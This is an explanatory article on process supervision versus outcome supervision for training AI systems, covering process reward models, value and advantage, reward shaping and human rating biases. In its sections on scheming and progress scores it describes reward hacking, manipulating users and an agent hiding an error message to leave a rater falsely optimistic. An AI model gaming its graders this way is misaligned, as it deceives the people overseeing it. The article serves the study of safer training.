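# Judging an AI's intermediate steps before the results are known

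## Rewarding steps instead of results

Process supervision trains an artificial intelligence (AI) system by rewarding each step of its work according to a judgment of that step. Outcome supervision, the more familiar approach, rewards only the final result. A step is any unit of work that someone rates separately, such as a line of reasoning, a command sent to a computer or a decision about which experiment to run next. Process supervision depends on a judge who can tell good steps from bad ones before the result is known, which is much easier for some kinds of work than for others.

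Both terms describe where the reward comes from in reinforcement learning. A system acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make the behavior that earned high rewards more likely. In a board game, a program can compute the reward, with one point for a win and nothing for a loss. No program can compute it for a good summary or sound legal advice, so developers collect human judgments on a sample of outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model can then score far more outputs than people could read. Developers can use its scores as the reward during training, or to pick the highest-scoring answer when the system attempts one problem many times.

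Learning to drive illustrates both kinds of supervision. An examiner who checks only whether the car reached its destination undamaged is using outcome supervision, while an instructor who comments on every mirror check and every gap the learner pulls into is using process supervision. The examiner's method takes little effort, but it passes a learner who ran two red lights on an empty road. The instructor catches the red lights, but only because they already know what good driving looks like.

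Suppose that during training a model writes a ten-step solution with a wrong step, but a later mistake happens to cancel it and the final answer is right. Outcome supervision makes all ten steps more likely next time, including the wrong ones. Process supervision gives the wrong steps a low reward whether or not the final answer is right.

Outcome rewards also encourage reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of an agent that exploits a bug in its simulator. Step rewards can be hacked too, since a judge can approve a bad step, but the judge at least examines the step where the exploit occurs.

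### From approval-directed agents to Ought

In 2014, before the idea had its current name, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed what he called approval-directed agents. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a later restatement, defines such an agent as one that maximizes V(a), how good the human operator would consider the action *a* upon reflection. The usual alternative is a goal-directed agent, which maximizes a utility function U that expresses numerically what its designers want to bring about.

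An approval-directed chess player makes the moves that its human overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano accepted that the agent's decisions could be no better than those of the weaker of the two, and hoped to raise that limit by making agent and overseer more capable together. In return, he expected milder failures. If the overseer rates carelessly, the agent does careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who could correct it. Christiano also told the overseer to give higher ratings to actions with better expected consequences, so approval was the overseer's forecast from the start.

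In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organization Ought, published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which introduced the terms now used for this idea. They observed that people often trust work whose results they have never seen. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. To build AI systems that earn trust in the same way, developers would have to break a long task into short subtasks that each make sense alone, then collect human demonstrations and feedback for each subtask.

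Ought illustrates the contrast with an AI adviser for business decisions. Under outcome supervision, the adviser trains on business returns and learns to choose actions that look good in hindsight. Under process supervision, it imitates actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help evaluate them thoroughly. Ought also described a hybrid, in which people pick several actions that look about equally good in advance and an opaque predictor of long-term returns chooses among them. It expected most real systems to fall somewhere between the two kinds of supervision.

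Ought gave two reasons to prefer supervising process over outcomes. Outcomes are difficult or impossible to collect for tasks such as forecasting over decades or setting policy, so a method that needs them cannot train systems for that work. And a capable enough system trained on outcomes will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the job. But Ought conceded that training a whole system end to end on a single measure nearly always improves performance on that measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained that way had already displaced more structured ones. Process supervision would have to compete on performance, and as of 2022 nobody had shown that it could on a task in ordinary language.

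### The two founding experiments

DeepMind ran the first direct test later that year. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. It measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained only on final answers got the correct total, 12, using the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

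The researchers rewarded a model only for correct final answers as the outcome-based extreme, and trained a model to imitate full solutions written by people as the process-based extreme. They also trained two reward models. The outcome reward model learned to predict, after every step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The process reward model (PRM) learned from human raters to judge whether the steps so far were correct. At test time, each system wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

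| Training | Selection among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Reward for right final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
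| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Imitation, then reward from the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |
| Imitation, then reward from the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |

The two approaches were nearly equal on final answers, and outcome supervision needed far less human labor, a few tokens of text per question instead of hundreds. Process supervision improved the reasoning, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the ranges of error rates overlap. The low end of each range counts an error only when both raters marked it, and the high end counts it when either did. Raters agreed 87% of the time on whether a whole solution was sound, but a chance-corrected measure of their agreement was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect.

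In the last row of the table, a reward model that had seen only final answers unexpectedly produced reasoning as clean as any. Uesato and colleagues found that this model's scores matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the final-answer labels it had trained on (77%). They guess that recognizing a correct step is simpler for a model than working out the answer. They warned against expecting the same outside mathematics. A wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, but in other work bad behavior can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting more satisfaction.

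OpenAI followed in May 2023 with a larger experiment, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), which used models built on GPT-4 and a much harder set of mathematics problems called MATH. Its raters produced PRM800K, a public dataset of 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They labelled a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, for example technically valid but a poor suggestion. An appendix to the paper's first version (2023) defines neutral differently, as a correct and easily checked step that does not move the solution forward. So a positive label reflected some judgment about progress as well as correctness.

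Lightman and colleagues supervised each solution only up to its first incorrect step. For a correct solution, outcome and process labels then carry the same information. For an incorrect one, the process labels add only the location of the first mistake, which keeps the comparison fair and the cost to the raters similar. The trained PRM gives each step a probability of being correct, and the score of a solution is the product of these probabilities:

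score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of about 0.60, so a long solution needs high confidence throughout.

To compare the two kinds of supervision, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and had a reward model pick one. The process reward model (PRM) picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%. But the outcome model's training set was about ten times larger, while the PRM's contained many wrong solutions that earlier versions of the PRM had rated highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, and process supervision did better at every dataset size.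 In that test, however, the large PRM labeled the training solutions in place of human raters, which is a weakness.

OpenAI did not use these step scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, and the paper says that reinforcement learning on that model was outside its scope. However, OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". The experiment supports only the narrower claim that training on step labels produces a better judge of finished solutions than training on result labels. The announcement also says it was unknown how far the results would generalize beyond mathematics.

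In both experiments the raters could see the right answer. Uesato and colleagues gave theirs the full reference solution next to the model's attempt and asked for the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the solution. Whether a step will have to be undone depends on what comes later, but a rater can check this against the reference solution. OpenAI's raters had the correct final answer but no reference solution, according to the appendix. OpenAI also used final answers to choose which work the raters saw, deliberately picking convincing solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The founding experiments therefore left open how well anyone judges a step without knowing the result.

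### Why step rewards matter for scheming

Safety researchers say an AI system is scheming when it hides its own goals while appearing to cooperate. In one form, called training gaming, the system behaves well in training to earn reward, as a means to some other goal. Such a plan may take many steps, most of which look harmless. Outcome supervision can reinforce the plan because a high reward at the end strengthens every step that led there.

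Step rewards are meant to remove that incentive. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that talks to the same users repeatedly. If its reward is total user satisfaction, it gains by steering users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a rater scores each action by itself, the assistant may still change what users want, but the action that caused the change earns no reward for it, so training does not encourage such changes. Uesato and colleagues list this among the motivations they did not test, and it cannot be tested on grade-school arithmetic. The argument also does not cover a system that already has a hidden goal and does good work at every step. Later training methods, including Google DeepMind's MONA, build on the same reasoning.

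This protection holds only if the step scores don't themselves depend on final results. Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who rates steps may be judging the steps themselves or deferring to their results. A rater who waits to see whether the user ended up happy before scoring the earlier actions is again rewarding manipulation, even if the scores are called step feedback. An AI grader can also reward results without anyone intending it. The outcome reward model in the DeepMind experiment scored every step, as a PRM does, but a system that maximizes those scores maximizes its estimated chance of final success. Such graders are common. *LeanPRM* (2026) reports that step labels mostly come either from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations, in which a model finishes the task many times from a given step and a program counts the successes.

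Developers rely on outcomes partly because few tasks have steps as easy to check as arithmetic. A rater can confirm in seconds that sixty cookies at ten cents each cost six dollars, whatever the rest of the solution does with the number. An expert may be able to check the steps of a chip layout in a similar way, but Uesato and colleagues note that this would take detailed knowledge of chip design, while power consumption and area can be measured once the layout exists. Steps are even harder to judge for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by using software and other tools. When an agent searches one archive before another, or rewrites a function that already worked, a rater can't point to a mistake at that moment. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the correctness of a single agent action as "not clear-cut", unlike that of a step in mathematics, and as something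 that developers have to estimate from eventual outcomes.

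## What a step score can measure

A rater who cannot call an agent's action right or wrong can still ask whether it was a good step. A good step may be one that contains no error, one that brings the task closer to success, or the best choice given what the system knew at the time, and there may be other meanings. A step often meets one of these standards and fails another. A doctor who orders the most informative test available and gets an inconclusive result has chosen well but made no progress. A burglar who opens a safe by guessing the combination on the first try has succeeded, even though guessing was a poor choice.

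Researchers often use the name "process reward model" (PRM) for models whose scores mean different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a PRM as a model that estimates whether a step is "useful or correct". *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains PRMs to detect errors, but mentions other work in which a PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses changes in a reward model's score to judge correctness, classifying a step in a mathematical solution as correct if the score rises by enough across that step.

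### Correctness

A correctness score, such as the one from OpenAI's PRM, estimates the probability that a step is correct. The training labels in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, like OpenAI's, stop at the first error, after which the meaning of correctness "may become ambiguous". For example, a later step might add two numbers correctly when one of them is already wrong, so the arithmetic is valid but the claim about the problem is false.

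*Deep Reinforcement Learning* turns this probability into a reward by taking its logarithm. The logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of any smaller probability is negative, so a step that is certainly correct gets a reward of 0 and a doubtful one gets a penalty. The penalties add up, just as OpenAI's product of probabilities shrank with every doubtful step. Because the reward doesn't measure whether a step brings the solution closer to an answer, a system trained on it alone does best by writing little, and only what nobody could doubt.

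### Value and advantage

Measuring progress requires a number for how well the task is going. Let the state *s* be the task together with everything that has happened so far, and let R be the final reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Reinforcement learning then defines three quantities:

V(s) = the expected R from state s onward

Q(s, a) = the expected R if the system takes step a in state s and then continues as usual

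A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the value of the state, which is the probability of success when the reward is 1 or 0. A is the advantage of the step, or how much the step raises the expected final reward compared with the system's usual next step.

Both numbers depend on which system finishes the task, which Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) call the prover in *Rewarding Progress*. Suppose that a step raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 0.10 to 0.20. If the prover is the same model with four attempts, and a checker recognizes any correct answer, the chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the step seems worth 0.25 instead of 0.10. With 32 attempts, the chance rises from 0.97 to almost 1, and the step seems worth only 0.03. In a search experiment with a small model, Setlur and colleagues got better results from a prover with four attempts than from one with two or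 32.

A step with a positive advantage is better than the usual one, but a still better step may have been available. The optimal advantage, used by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, instead compares the step with the best one available, assuming that the system makes the best choice at every later point. The best step in any state has an optimal advantage of 0, and every worse step has a negative one. This gives a precise definition of "the best choice given what was known", and Knox and colleagues argue that it also describes human preferences better than accumulated reward does.

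### A debugging example

An agent that has to fix a bug in a program might start with a 0.40 chance of success. If it first writes a test that reliably reproduces the bug, that chance might rise to 0.55.

The agent then tests the hypothesis that the bug comes from stale data in a cache. The hypothesis has a 30% chance of being right, in which case V rises to 0.9. If it is wrong, V falls to 0.5, because the agent has used up time and ruled out its best explanation. The expected V after the test is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, so the step is worth 0.62 − 0.55 = +0.07 when the agent chooses it. The hypothesis turns out to be wrong, so comparing V before and after the same step gives 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05. Finally the agent finds the real cause and fixes it, and V becomes 1.

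| Step | V before | Expected V when chosen | V after | Judgment | Luck | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a test that reproduces the bug | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | +0.15 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Test the cache hypothesis | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 | +0.07 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Fix the bug | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Whole task | | | | +0.72 | −0.12 | +0.60 |

None of these steps contains an error, so all three would get the same correctness score. A foresight rating, given before the rater sees a step's consequences, would ideally match the judgment column. A hindsight rating, given afterward, tends toward the last column and penalizes the agent for a sensible experiment.

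The split between judgment and luck comes from Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*. They treat the environment as a second player, called nature, which decides what happens after the agent has acted. Judgment is the agent's advantage A. Luck, which they write as B, is nature's advantage: the value of the state that actually followed minus the value expected when the agent acted. Without discounting, which means giving later rewards less weight, their result is

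final reward = V(start) + sum of all A + sum of all B

For the debugging task this gives 0.40 + 0.72 − 0.12 = 1.

Whether the result here was luck depends on what the rater knows. The bug had the same cause all along, but the agent didn't know it. A rater who had already found the cause would have known that the cache test would fail, and would have scored the step −0.05 before the agent ran it. To reward good decisions, a rater has to judge from what the agent could have known, which is difficult for anyone who knows the answer.

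### Progress scores add up to the outcome

In the last column of the table, 0.15 − 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.60, which is exactly 1 − 0.40. This happens in every task. If each step's score is the change in value across it, the sum is

[V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … + [V(s_T) − V(s_T−1)] = V(s_T) − V(s₀)

Without discounting, the progress scores over a whole task form a telescoping sum, in which every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. This leaves the final value minus V(s₀), the value before the system began. The final value is the outcome, and the system can't change V(s₀), so a system trained on this sum is trained on the outcome, however many separate scores it receives.

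Errors in the intermediate values do not change the total. If the rater mistakenly thinks ruling out the cache raised the chance of success to 0.80, the scores become 0.15, 0.25 and 0.20, which still add up to 0.60. Progress scores therefore provide none of the protection against scheming that motivated step rewards. An agent that passes the final check by deception, in ten harmless-looking steps, gets the same total as one that did the work.

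Scores based on judgment alone do not telescope, since their total of 0.72 leaves out the bad luck. But luck averages out over many attempts. As long as the scores are exact, a system that raises its expected total of advantages raises its expected final reward by the same amount. Pan and Schölkopf derive this from the same equation. Scoring by foresight then removes noise from the training signal without changing the goal. But if the rater wrongly expects the cache test to bring V to 0.80, the step earns +0.25, and no later score subtracts the excess, because the next step starts from the 0.50 that the rater sees after the test fails. Over a long task, an agent can accumulate excess credit by proposing experiments that sound better than they are.

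Often nobody learns the outcome. The last value is then only the rater's belief, so the step scores add up to the rater's final belief minus the initial one. If the initial belief is 0.40, an agent that hides the error message and leaves the rater 95% sure that the bug is gone scores 0.55, almost as much as the 0.60 for a real, confirmed repair. An agent that admits it found nothing and leaves the rater at 0.10 scores −0.30. Training on these scores teaches a system to leave the rater optimistic.

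### Potential-based shaping

Researchers studied this cancellation long before anyone trained language models on steps. Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to a task to speed up learning, can teach the wrong behavior. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm taught a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

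The remedy came from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state after the step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With this addition, the original and shaped tasks have the same optimal policies (rules for choosing steps). The bicycle would lose on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. The proof shows that shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every step available in a state, so the ranking of those steps doesn't change.

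Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which Bahrpeyma (2026) restates in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. No other form of added reward for transitions between states is guaranteed to be safe in every task, but a different form may be safe in a particular task.

The theorem holds under several conditions:

- The original reward for the task stays in place, and the shaping reward comes on top of it.
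- In a task that never ends, γ must be below 1 and the potentials must stay within fixed bounds.
- In a task that ends, the potential of the final state must not depend on what the system did. The usual choice is zero.
- If γ is 1, the task must also be certain to end.
- The potentials may change during training, but the number added when the system enters a state must be the same number subtracted when it leaves.

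A rater can easily violate the last condition. If the rater puts the chance of success at 0.55 after one step, then rereads the work and scores the next step as though the chance had been 0.50, the agent keeps an unearned bonus of 0.05.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why the potential of a task's final state matters. Suppose one ending is worth 100 points and another is worth nothing, but the designer gives the good ending a potential of 10 and the worthless one 1,000. A system trained on the shaped reward will prefer the worthless ending whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. A rater who is too optimistic about the final state has the same effect. Bahrpeyma adds that when a model learns the potentials from data, designers have to set the final one to zero themselves, since learning does not guarantee it.

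Progress scores are shaping rewards whose potential Φ is the value V. The last step of the debugging task earns the final reward of 1 plus a shaping reward of 0 − 0.50, which gives the +0.50 in the table. If the designer sets the final potential to zero but provides no final reward, the scores add up to −0.40 whatever the agent does, so their total gives it nothing to learn from. So when the total over the whole task matters, progress scoring needs either the real outcome or someone's belief about it.

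The theorem describes which behavior is best under the reward, not how quickly a system finds it, and the potentials can greatly affect that speed. According to Klassen, if Φ equals the value under optimal play, every state of the shaped task has an optimal value of 0, which would make learning easy. Knox and colleagues point out that the reward is then the optimal advantage, so the system can act well without planning by taking the step with the highest immediate score.

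### What breaks the equivalence

A correctness score is not a change in any potential, so its values do not cancel out across steps, and a system trained on it optimizes for something other than the outcome. Suppose a model drops a minus sign in line 3 of a solution and restores it in line 5. A correctness score still penalizes line 3 after the repair. A progress score might give −0.10 for the slip and +0.10 for the repair, so the model gains nothing by making mistakes in order to fix them. If the model nearly always catches such slips, both progress scores will be close to zero.

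Developers who estimate a step's value by letting a model finish the solution many times often find that some attempts reach the right answer from an incorrect step. *GenPRM* (2025) reports many such steps, and counts a step as good only if it is "both correct and beneficial". It measures benefit by dividing the success rate after the step by the rate before it. Requiring every good step to raise the success rate gave poor results, so *GenPRM* uses a less strict rule. Setlur and colleagues go further and argue that correctness is the wrong target, because a model may have to write simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer.

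A correct step that achieves nothing, such as restating the question, gets a perfect correctness score but a progress score of zero, because it leaves V, the chance of success, unchanged. A score based on the level of V rather than the change in it rewards this step too, and rewards it most when success is already likely. In the debugging example, the levels after each step add up to 0.55 + 0.50 + 1.00 = 2.05. If the agent reruns its first test right away, the total rises by another 0.55.

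The level after a step also depends on the position the step started from. Setlur and colleagues describe a search with a promising partial solution and an unpromising one. A step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from the promising one can still end at a higher level than a step that raises it by 0.20 from the other. A search that keeps the steps with the highest levels would then keep the harmful step and discard the useful one.

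At any single point in a task, levels and advantages rank the possible steps identically because they differ only by V(s). Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that training on either would give the same result if it covered every possible step. But training samples only a few steps, and a high level reinforces whichever step the model happened to try. When they trained on levels, the model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", and it did not recover across several training runs. Training on advantages avoids this because rephrasing gets roughly zero reward.

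Training can also prevent the cancellation by crediting each step with its own score and ignoring the later ones. This makes the optimization horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count when training adjusts the current step, as short as possible. Suppose the rater thinks writing the first test was a waste of time and scores it −0.05. If training adds up all the scores, the later scores start from the rater's lower estimate and make up the difference, so the total is still 0.60. If only the step's own score counts, the agent learns to stop writing such tests. An early step that makes a later deception possible also gets no credit, unless the rater sees some use in it. One-step training loses some useful steps, but it doesn't reinforce steps for later results that the rater can't foresee.

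This trade-off exists only where the rater's scores differ from the true advantages. Knox and colleagues prove that if the reward is the exact optimal advantage, the best behavior is the same however far ahead training looks. Learned scores contain errors, so the horizon matters again. A system that plans ahead may find a loop of steps with a positive total, like the bicycle's circles, and repeat it. Setlur and colleagues similarly found that rewarding a model for its own exact advantages produces the same training update as rewarding outcomes alone. They therefore measured progress with a different prover and added it to the outcome reward, which gave two of Google's Gemma models test accuracy more than 7% higher than outcome reward alone. If the step scores perfectly predict a flawed measure of success, a short horizon can't protect against that flaw, because the step that leads to exploiting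 it will have the highest score.

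## How people rate steps: ratings as forecasts

People rate a step by looking at it and giving it a score, without calculating a probability of success. Researchers have to work out from experiments which quantity the score resembles. If a rating is a forecast, it should change when the rater's expectations change, even if the step stays the same. Researchers have tested this on small tasks where the best route is easy to define.

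### Praise depends on the learner

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow goal as fast as possible without entering any green cells. After every move, the participant set a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise and treats).

The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two rounds, bad dogs walked straight through the green cells, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour, so all three groups rated the same first move, which reached neither the goal nor a green cell.

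The average score for that move was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Earlier training methods assumed that feedback on a move did not depend on how the learner usually behaved. Researchers had already noticed that trainers give less praise as training goes on. The trainers might have been getting tired, but fatigue can't explain why the same move earned praise from one group and punishment from the others.

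MacGlashan and colleagues argue that advantage is a good model of such feedback because it compares a step with the learner's usual behavior. Suppose three steps are available, with Q values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the learner nearly always takes the worst one, V is about 0.2 and the middle step has an advantage of +0.3. Once the learner nearly always takes the best one, V is about 0.9 and the middle step has an advantage of −0.4. A trainer who follows advantage would praise the middle step early on and criticize it later. A step's advantage also shrinks toward zero as the learner adopts it, which would explain the declining praise.

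Their training algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the human score *f* directly where a standard algorithm would use an estimate of the advantage:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of numbers that control the learner's behavior, π(s, a) is the probability that it takes step *a* in state *s*, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Moving θ along the gradient ∇π makes the step more likely, so a positive score raises the step's probability and a negative score lowers it. If the scores equal the true advantages on average, the method converges to a local optimum, meaning behavior that no small change would improve. The researchers used COACH to teach a physical robot five behaviors.

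Advantage only partly explains the dog experiment. The participants with an alright dog had seen the same detour twice before, so the move had an advantage of about zero. Yet they punished it at least as much as the participants whose dog had become worse. They may also have been comparing the move with the best route, which is the comparison the optimal advantage measures. But a move's optimal advantage doesn't depend on what the dog did earlier, so it can't explain why participants praised the bad dogs.

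The shifting baseline matters to anyone who reuses old ratings. A rater may give a mediocre step a high score when it comes from an early, weak model, but not when the same step comes from a later one. Asking raters to compare two steps from the same state reduces the problem, because both advantages subtract the same baseline, V(s). Their answer may still depend on who they imagine finishing the task.

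### Partial return and regret

Developers often learn rewards from people's comparisons of two short segments of behavior. They usually assume that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that this ignores where the segment leads. In their example, one segment ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first car has lost nothing yet, so its segment has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

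Under the partial-return model, the probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

P = logistic(partial return₁ − partial return₂)

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Knox and colleagues replace partial return with regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best ones:

regret = sum of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] over the steps of the segment

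P = logistic(regret₂ − regret₁)

V* and Q* are values that assume the best choice at every later point, so regret is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. When every action has a certain result, the sum simplifies to

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

The last term, V*(end), is a forecast of what will happen after the segment stops, so someone who follows the regret model is judging the future as well as the behavior in the segment.

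To test the two models, the researchers had people compare segments of a van's route through a 10-by-10 grid of streets. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost one or two dollars depending on the road surface. Coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. Participants first learned the rules by driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

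| Model | Prediction error on unseen preferences | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the error, a cross-entropy loss, into a geometric mean probability. Regret predicted people's choices modestly better, but much of what they chose remains unexplained. A more direct test held the difference in partial return constant, and people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. So their preferences depended on the expected future as well as on the rewards they could see.

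Knox and colleagues also trained reward functions on these preferences. Both the regret model and the partial-return model always led to nearly optimal driving with about 180 or more preferences, but the regret model did so more often with roughly 20 to 90. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons only to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random driving without it.

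Every move in the grid had a fixed result, so a good decision could never end badly. The data therefore can't show whether people judge the decision or its consequences when chance affects the result. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question.

### What a learned preference score contains

In a 2023 follow-up, Knox and colleagues examine what happens when developers assume that people judge by partial return but people judge by regret. The standard training procedure finds a function *g* whose sums over segments best predict the preferences. The same procedure makes *g* approximate the reward if people judge by partial return, and the optimal advantage if they judge by regret. A developer may therefore have an advantage function while believing it is a reward function.

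Taking the highest-scoring step works when the scores are an advantage function, but adding them up over a long task, as one would with rewards, requires more care. Comparisons between segments of equal length reveal only differences in score, so adding 0.1 to every step would fit the preferences equally well. But a system that maximizes the total would then gain 0.1 from each extra step and might put off finishing. Subtracting 0.1 could make it stop too early. In 1,080 simulated runs, choosing the highest-scoring step and maximizing the total performed differently in 75. The researchers had predicted which method would do better from the best total available in a loop, and were right in 73 of those cases.

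Knox and colleagues use this to explain why developers train chat assistants such as ChatGPT to maximize the score of each reply without counting later turns. The scores come from people comparing single replies. If a score is an advantage, the rater has already considered how the reply will affect the rest of the conversation, so ignoring later scores is correct. Ignoring them would be odd if the score were a reward, since rewards are supposed to accumulate.

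The 2023 experiments did not test this interpretation on people. The researchers generated all the preferences with the regret model itself, so the results show what follows if people judge by regret, but not whether they do. Neither these experiments nor the dog and van experiments observed people labeling a language model's reasoning steps, so the claim that step labels are forecasts rests on an analogy with simpler tasks.

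### Raters who know how it ended

A rater who has seen the result no longer needs to forecast it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, studied how knowing the result changes judgments of a decision. They acknowledge that results are often useful evidence, because a bad one may mean that the decision-maker knew of a danger that the judge doesn't know about. That possibility is a good reason to investigate a space shuttle accident. To rule out such hidden knowledge, they gave participants every probability that the decision-maker had.

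In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that keeps him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Participants read one version in which the operation succeeded and another in which the man died, and they rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision. Other cases involved gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where the decision-maker could not have had hidden information.

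| Decision | Scale | Rating after a good result | Rating after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses the same surgery | −3 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | −3 to 3 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Man takes an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Man takes a 50% chance of $200 over a certain $100 | −30 to 30 | 3.0 | −8.9 |

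In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical cases on a seven-point scale, and their ratings averaged 0.70 points higher for cases with good results than for matched cases with bad ones. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. Ratings also depended on results that never happened. When a man took a certain $200 instead of a gamble, participants rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if it would have won.

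People showed this bias even when they thought results shouldn't count. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether results should count. Seven said no, but all seven gave higher ratings to successes. Four students believed they had ignored the results, but all four had been influenced by them.

In another experiment, 111 students decided whether to let a fellow student choose a gamble for them. The fellow student first drew from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes more sense after a loss than after a win, because a loss suggests that the unknown deck is a poor one. But the participants trusted the luckier student over the one who made the better decision. After two wins, 13 became more willing to let the fellow student choose and one became less willing, while after two losses, three became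 more willing and 12 became less willing.

The first experiment was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 online participants in a preregistered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They again found that outcomes affected how people judged decisions.

Professional knowledge doesn't remove the effect either. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 practicing anesthesiologists 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

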